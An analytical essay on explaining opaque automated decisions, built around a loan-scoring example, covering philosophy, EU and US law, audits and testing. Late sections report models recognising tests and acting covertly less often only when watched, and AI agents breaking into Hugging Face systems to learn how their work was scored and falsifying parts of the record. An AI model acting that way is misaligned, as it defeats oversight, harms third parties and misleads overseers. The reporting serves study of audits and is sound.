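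Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can have it independently checked. In some areas, though, nobody can list the criteria for a good decision in advance. An editor choosing a first novel, for example, may recognise qualities she could not have specified. If she had to choose only on grounds that a rejected author could check, she would probably choose worse. Cordasco and Véliz think this trade-off between checkable reasons and good decisions affects both people and AI systems, so self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to a detailed explanation.

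That seems right for publishing and for many kinds of hiring. It matters less for the lender, which knows what it wants to predict and uses three inputs that can be checked. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that legality, fairness and trust sometimes require detailed explanations, so the applicant may be owed one on those grounds even if they are right about self-advocacy.

### Vaassen on planning a life

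A system can leave people unable to plan even if it is accurate and fair and they can challenge its decisions. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for all government jobs. No other method picks better candidates. People trust it, the government takes responsibility for its mistakes, and anyone can ask for a second assessment by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers in its questionnaire. A student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether to aim for high grades or an exchange programme, or whether she was wrong to give up her role in the student union for an extra mathematics course.

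Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine autonomy, by which he means the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. He calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. He counts something as a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome or its probability, so someone who doesn't know the causes doesn't know how to affect the result. He adds that people are less responsible for failing to reach a goal if they could not find out how to reach it.

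On this argument, the student needs information before she applies. A rejection from GOV-1 may come too late for her to change anything, and a second assessment would not give her back the years she spent on the wrong preparation. The loan applicant can reapply in a few months, so an explanation after the refusal is more useful to her than to the student.

One objection to Vaassen's argument is that it covers too much. People plan their lives around decisions they cannot predict, such as whether a future employer will like them, and they don't usually think this violates their autonomy. Vaassen accepts that human decision-makers can pose the same threat as AI. This answers the charge that he holds AI to a double standard, but it makes his claim very broad. He could reply that GOV-1 controls every job of a certain kind, whereas a candidate who fails to impress one employer can try another.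 His argument would then be strongest where a single system controls access to something important, and weaker where there are alternatives, such as many lenders with different criteria.

A second difficulty is that people would act on what they learned. If every student joined an exchange programme because GOV-1 rewarded it, participation would be a weaker sign of who was suited to the job. The government might have to choose between a slightly better prediction and a rule that people can use to plan. Vaassen gives a reason to prefer the second option, but does not show that the government should always choose it.

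He also concedes that not every causal explanation is useful. A candidate gains nothing from learning that one node in the network activated another and inhibited a third, even if it is true. Reporting the smallest change that would have altered the result is not enough either, since one person can easily take an evening course while another would find it easier to move house. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such advice assumes that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do, and that it has no important effects elsewhere in her life. The applicant could raise her income with a night job, but only by leaving her children with somebody else. To take this into account, the lender would need to know a good deal about her family, and asking would be intrusive. Offering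 several possible changes, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, avoids most of the problem.

### Causes and reasons

The lender can explain in two ways why it refused the applicant. It can name the causes by saying that her score was below 0.3 and that less debt or more income would have raised it enough. Or it can offer reasons that might justify the refusal, such as that people with large debts relative to their income often fail to repay, and that another loan could make their position worse.

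The cause of a decision can differ from the reason given to justify it. If a network refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, the postcode caused the refusal but may not justify it. The lender might defend the refusal by pointing to her debt, which could be a good reason in general but had no effect on this decision. To contest the refusal properly, she needs to know what produced it and why the lender thinks that was an acceptable basis for deciding.

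Researchers in explainable AI have mostly worked on causal explanations. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, want them to add justifications, which set out the norms and values behind an organisation's use of a system. Their example is a system that Austria's employment service planned to use for rating jobseekers' employability. Their sample explanation addresses whether a wrong classification could harm someone, and gives arguments on both sides so that jobseekers can form their own view.

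A justification of this kind is possible even for a neural network. People chose to predict repayment, to use these three inputs and to approve scores of at least 0.3, though they did not choose the weights. They can defend those choices or admit that they have no good defence. They could have predicted profit instead, which might have favoured borrowers who repay slowly and pay more interest. Their only justification for what the hidden units compute is that the network as a whole predicts repayment well.

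Kolářová and Schmude also suggest that people may accept an unfavourable decision more easily if they agree with the organisation's aims. A lender would welcome this effect whether or not its decision was correct, so acceptance is a poor test of a justification. They seem aware of this risk, because they want justifications that people can challenge, and they insist that institutions should be mainly responsible for checking whether automated decisions are legitimate.

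### An explanation suited to the person who receives it

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Elena Esposito argues that explanations of algorithms can work like the ones people give for their own decisions. Drawing on Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, she treats an explanation as a reformulation that gives the other person further clues, so that they can understand from their own perspective what the system did and why. The explanation does not have to reveal the machine's internal process, and may differ from it.

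This fits the view that opacity depends on who is asking and why. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also distinguishes explanations by their subject, including the rationale for a decision, the data behind it and the steps taken to ensure fairness. For the applicant, an explanation of the data could reveal the wrong debt, and an explanation of the rationale could show that the error mattered.

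Esposito's account is better at describing the form of a good explanation than at protecting people from a bad one, because a false explanation that is fluent and relevant can also leave the applicant feeling that she understands. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* raises the same concern as Rudin, that post-hoc explanations may be wrong, and concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only if the model is interpretable.

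That conclusion goes too far. Some methods do approximate the model, but the lender can also rerun its own network with a lower debt, and the new score comes from the network itself. An explanation based on such a test can be true without describing the network's weights. The applicant doesn't need to see inside the network, but someone needs to have tested the explanation against it.

### What the law requires

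Laws on credit and automated decisions treat notice and explanation as different duties, and one can exist without the other.

| Law | Must the applicant learn that AI is used? | Must she get an account of her refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | yes, if the decision is fully automated | yes, on request, under the same condition |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | yes, from December 2027 | yes, on request, if the decision was based on the system's output |
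| US federal credit law | no | yes, the main reasons |

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may use automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask whether such a decision exists and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this includes an explanation of an individual decision. Vaassen, following Wachter and colleagues, wrote in 2022 that it does not.

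In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of how their personal data was used to reach it. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the firm had assessed her, she learned only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received indicated very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

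The Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information the firm had to give her. He said the firm should give her the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted it to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

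The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. A firm cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complex. It would also have to explain any difference between the assessment it described to her and the one that led to the refusal.

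People can look for wrong inputs under another part of Article 15, which gives them access to their personal data. The Court thus distinguishes seeing the data from understanding the decision, and the loan applicant may need both. The words "actually applied" also rule out a convenient explanation based on factors that played no part in the result. But the judgment does not require the firm to show that its criteria are good.

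Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise such secrets, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, although the person may have to rely on officials to check an explanation that she cannot check herself.

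Because the rules cover only decisions that are *solely* automated, a lender might seem able to avoid them by having an employee approve every result. The Court narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It would matter in the courts, for example, where judges may use opaque AI as an aid. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*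 (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines this situation.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement, so it is debatable whether the delay affects it. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, an applicant would be unwise to rely on it before those duties begin. Until then, the GDPR remains her best route to an explanation.

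Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application does not have to mention that it used AI, but it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under the implementing regulation, the lender cannot tell her only that her score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate and specific reasons. That duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain in force even if the Bureau withdrew the guidance.

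If the lender relied on a credit agency's report, a separate law entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it. She could then discover that the agency still listed the card she had paid off. She may learn much less from the lender's reasons because, according to the regulation's official commentary, a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

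The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare an applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and list the factors on which she fell furthest behind. As with the Shapley values, the choice of comparison can change which reasons the lender lists. It might name both her income and her debt under one comparison, and only her income under another. She could receive a lawful and truthful letter and still not know that a slightly smaller debt would have got her the loan.

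## Can testing, audits and appeals do the work of explanation?

The lender might answer that its applicant does not need an explanation. She may already have enough protection if the network predicts repayment well in tests, auditors check it for bias and an employee reviews complaints. Some defenders of opaque systems propose such measures as a substitute for explanation, and their best precedent comes from medicine.

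### Relying on what nobody understands

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London points out that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong, so a careful test of whether something works can be a better guide than a theory of how it works. He wants developers to show that an AI system is accurate at a well-defined task, and doctors to use it only for that task.

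The history of heart drugs supports him. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with them were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but in a large American trial reported in 1989, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. Doctors had a good explanation of why the drugs should help, and they learned only from the trial that the drugs were killing people.

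Juan Durán and Nico Formanek put forward a more general version of this argument in 2018, which they call computational reliabilism. They accept Humphreys's point that no person can follow every step of some computations, but they deny that this makes the results untrustworthy. A person is justified in believing a result, they argue, if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

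- verification and validation, which check that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results match observations;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes in the model or its assumptions;
- the record of earlier successes and failures with similar methods;
- the knowledge of experts in the field.

The lender could collect all four kinds of evidence without interpreting any hidden units. For example, it could compare the network's scores with actual repayments, or train several networks and see how often they agree.

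The main objection is that tests cover only the conditions tested. A 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues describes a case from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. The neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data contained a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided against using the network, which had probably picked up the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody had noticed.

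More testing on records from those hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records would also have reflected the effect of intensive care. The prediction would have become dangerous only when doctors acted on it and sent asthmatic patients home. Someone reading the rule could see the problem at once.

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't tell how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even if a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 cases chosen at random from those the lender can check, its true error rate could still be 0.3%, since a system with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Applying this estimate to future applicants assumes that they will resemble past ones.

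London's comparison has another weakness when applied to lending. A patient and her doctor normally want the same thing, so greater accuracy serves them both. A lender, however, wants to avoid losses, and a network can help it do that while refusing many people who would have repaid. Good average performance also doesn't help an applicant whose file wrongly lists a debt.

### Challenging a decision without knowing how it was made

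Complaints could reveal some of the errors that tests miss. Walmsley suggests contestability, the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it reviewed, as a substitute when functional transparency is unattainable. He argues that people can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how it was made. One complaint about COMPAS was that some defendants could not cross-examine it as they could a human witness.

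He describes three ways to make a system contestable. A person can review the output and treat it as one piece of evidence, as a judge might weigh a COMPAS score against the defence's arguments. During development, developers can ask future users what seems inaccurate or unfair. They can also feed challenges back into training as error signals, much as a music service learns from the songs its listeners reject.

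Walmsley offers all this tentatively. He grants that reviewers may be slow or biased, and that a defendant, unlike a music listener, has different goals from the system's operator, which in this case is the state. A defendant who could correct his own risk score would presumably always say it was too high. Walmsley also cites experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. A reviewer with that tendency may approve whatever the system recommends.

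The more basic difficulty is that a challenger needs grounds, though sometimes she has them without an explanation. If a facial recognition system mistakes her for a shoplifter, she can prove that she was somewhere else. Robodebt's victims could disprove a debt if they still had their payslips, because the claim was about money they had already earned. The loan applicant is in a worse position because the lender has made a prediction, and no document can prove that she would have repaid a loan she never received. She can dispute the data or the reasoning only if she knows what they were.

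Walmsley himself makes part of this reply. He notes that general discrimination is easier to detect than one discriminatory decision, because statistics can reveal a pattern, whereas an organisation can usually find a plausible defence for a single case. His example is a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on the CVs of past applicants and employees, most of them men. The tool marked down CVs containing words associated with women, and Amazon eventually scrapped it. A woman who received one rejection could hardly have discovered the bias, however good the appeals procedure was.

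Learning from appeals has the same limitation, because people who do not know why a lender refused them will often not appeal. Those who do are likely to be more confident and better advised, and a network trained on their successes might learn to favour people like them. Walmsley mentions a better signal, which is whether applicants predicted to default repaid their loans. To get it, the lender would have to approve a few applicants the network rejects, which would cost some money but also fill the gap in its test records.

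Contestability is still worth having, since a right to an explanation is of little use to someone who can't get a decision changed. But explanations also help people contest decisions. An applicant's appeal would be much stronger if she knew she had been rejected because of her debt.

### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the system

A lender could also defend the refusal on its merits, which would give the applicant reasons to contest. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, discuss a proposal of this kind by Anantharaman Muralidharan and colleagues to pair an opaque model with a language model that gives reasons why each recommendation is correct. For a medical decision, these might include the evidence for a treatment and how well it fits the patient's values. The reasons do not have to match how the opaque model reached its recommendation.

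The argument for this proposal is that a true account of how a model works is often useless to the person affected. Models tend to rely on proxies, which are inputs that are only correlated with what matters. In one example, a cancer patient called Hal learns that a system recommended palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because he likes to play badminton. This tells him something about the system but not whether palliative care is right for him. On this view, a person challenging a decision should ask whether it meets the right standard, not how the machine reached it. People also judge one another's decisions by the reasons they offer, a comparison also made in the double-standard debate.

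A justification could be useful to the loan applicant. If the lender justified its refusal by saying that a debt of 0.6 is too high for her income, she would notice that the figure is outdated. But the program that writes the justifications could give other reasons. A woman might read that a debt of 0.5 is too high, while the loan officer reads that the same debt is manageable for a man with the same income. Each statement could sound reasonable on its own. Neither applicant could find the contradiction, but auditors could by comparing many justifications.

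Lim and colleagues compare such a program to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Patients would have no reason to trust someone who can make a convincing case for anything, including a mistake. A program that did not defend bad recommendations would avoid this objection, but it would have to be good at identifying them. Lim and colleagues ask why, if it were also as accurate as the opaque model, we wouldn't use it to make the recommendations instead.

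They argue that transparency has a value of its own for doctors because it lets them engage critically with a model's advice. Suppose a doctor plans one treatment and a highly accurate model recommends another. If she can see that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, she may investigate and find a genetic risk she had overlooked, or she may conclude that the model has made one of its rare mistakes. If the model is opaque, she must either keep to a plan that is probably worse or abandon her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

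The two sides describe similar information, such as a patient's hobby or ethnicity, but disagree about its use. Much depends on who receives the information, because a doctor has the training and means to find out what a proxy stands for and Hal probably does not.

Even doctors do not always benefit from explanations. In an experiment published in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with the help of an AI model. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they could also see which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. Lim and colleagues take this study as a reason to design better explanations and train clinicians to use them. They claim only that transparency counts in a model's favour. A more accurate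 opaque model may still be the better choice, and in an emergency there may be no time to think about the model's reasons.

### What auditors can learn from inputs and outputs

Auditors can do what an individual applicant cannot, which is compare many cases, but how much they learn depends on what the company lets them see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access. Applied to the lender, they look like this:

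| Kind of access | What auditors can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | choose inputs and observe the outputs | compare scores for applications that differ only in time in job |
| Grey-box | also see some internal information | read the activations of the hidden units |
| White-box | examine and modify the whole model | derive the formula for the score from the weights |
| Outside-the-box | study how people built the system and use it | check whether the training records contained outdated debts |

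According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, auditors need at least black-box access to a system. This gives them direct evidence about the system, unlike a company's description, and lets them look for problems before anyone is harmed. Auditors can use the same method for a rule base and a neural network.

Auditors can test whether a system makes more errors for one group than for another if they have cases with known outcomes. The journalists who studied COMPAS had only its scores and defendants' later criminal records. They found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label.

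Whether an audit finds a disparity can depend on which test it uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and an auditor knows which 60 in each group would repay. The lender approves 60 men and 60 women, so its approval rates are equal. But 54 of the approved men would repay, compared with 42 of the approved women, so the lender has refused 10% of the creditworthy men and 30% of the creditworthy women. The audits New York City requires for hiring software compare groups' selection rates or scores, and such a comparison would not reveal this difference.

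Casper and colleagues argue that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased considerations that happen to cancel out. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the system's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. When auditors do find a failure, they can learn little from the outputs alone about its cause or how to repair it.

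A finite number of queries also cannot guarantee how a system will behave on other inputs without further assumptions. This limitation hardly affects the lender. If it records each of its three inputs to two decimal places, there are 101³, or about a million, possible applications, and an auditor could run every one of them in seconds. But with a language model, even 20-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁸⁰ combinations, so auditors have to guess which ones might cause trouble.

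White-box access can sometimes give an auditor stronger evidence than black-box access. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model flatters users by adapting to their political views. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. She would have much stronger evidence if she could inspect the model's activations and found no information about the user's politics in them. However, a simple test might miss information that the network stores in superposition, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect.

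Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or send their tests to run on the company's computers. Their case for more access is convincing for large models. For the lender, black-box tests and a look at its data would probably settle most questions.

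### When a model recognises the test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as an advantage of black-box audits that their results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice. That holds only if the system behaves the same way in an audit as in ordinary use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

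In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But the models sometimes wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this belief made covert actions less frequent. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour.

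Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, auditors will measure a rate of 7.9%, which is fairly close. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.5%, a twentieth of the true rate. Auditors could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but it may recognise one without writing that it has, and OpenAI has reported that its newest model's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

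Reliability is a weaker substitute for explanation if a model can recognise when it is being tested, because computational reliabilism needs test results that carry over to normal use. To find out whether they do, auditors may have to examine the model's activations, which is how Anthropic's researchers found signs that a model had recognised a test as fictional. The auditors would then need some of the understanding that good test results were supposed to make unnecessary. Companies could also monitor a model's behaviour after release, which would help with frequent, minor faults but is a poor way to discover a rare and serious one.

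The lender's network does not have this problem. Its three inputs are the same whether an auditor or a real applicant submits them, so the network cannot distinguish a test from a loan application.

### Finding out why after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. People soon knew whose agents were responsible, and investigators later identified the main model involved, an unreleased OpenAI model, but this did not explain why the agents had broken in.

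OpenAI published its findings on the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face on 26 August, alongside those of outside researchers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two of these researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how an automated program would score the agents' work, rather than to steal the answers. In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) calls this the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought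 and mentions others, such as finding solutions to their own tasks.

The cautious wording seems right. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts the agents had falsified small parts of the record. The investigators also could not run the main model, so they could read the reasons it had written down but could not test them in the usual way, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether it still acted the same.

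Even so, Wijk and colleagues learned far more about the agents' motives than anyone could have learned from the model's name, because OpenAI let them read its internal records, including the chains of thought. OpenAI had a say in what they could publish, but they state that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

The investigation did not cover how the agents had acquired these tendencies in training. This question concerns what Søgaard calls training-opacity, and investigators cannot answer it from a record of the agents' reasoning in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It expects a full investigation of this kind could take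 weeks or months.
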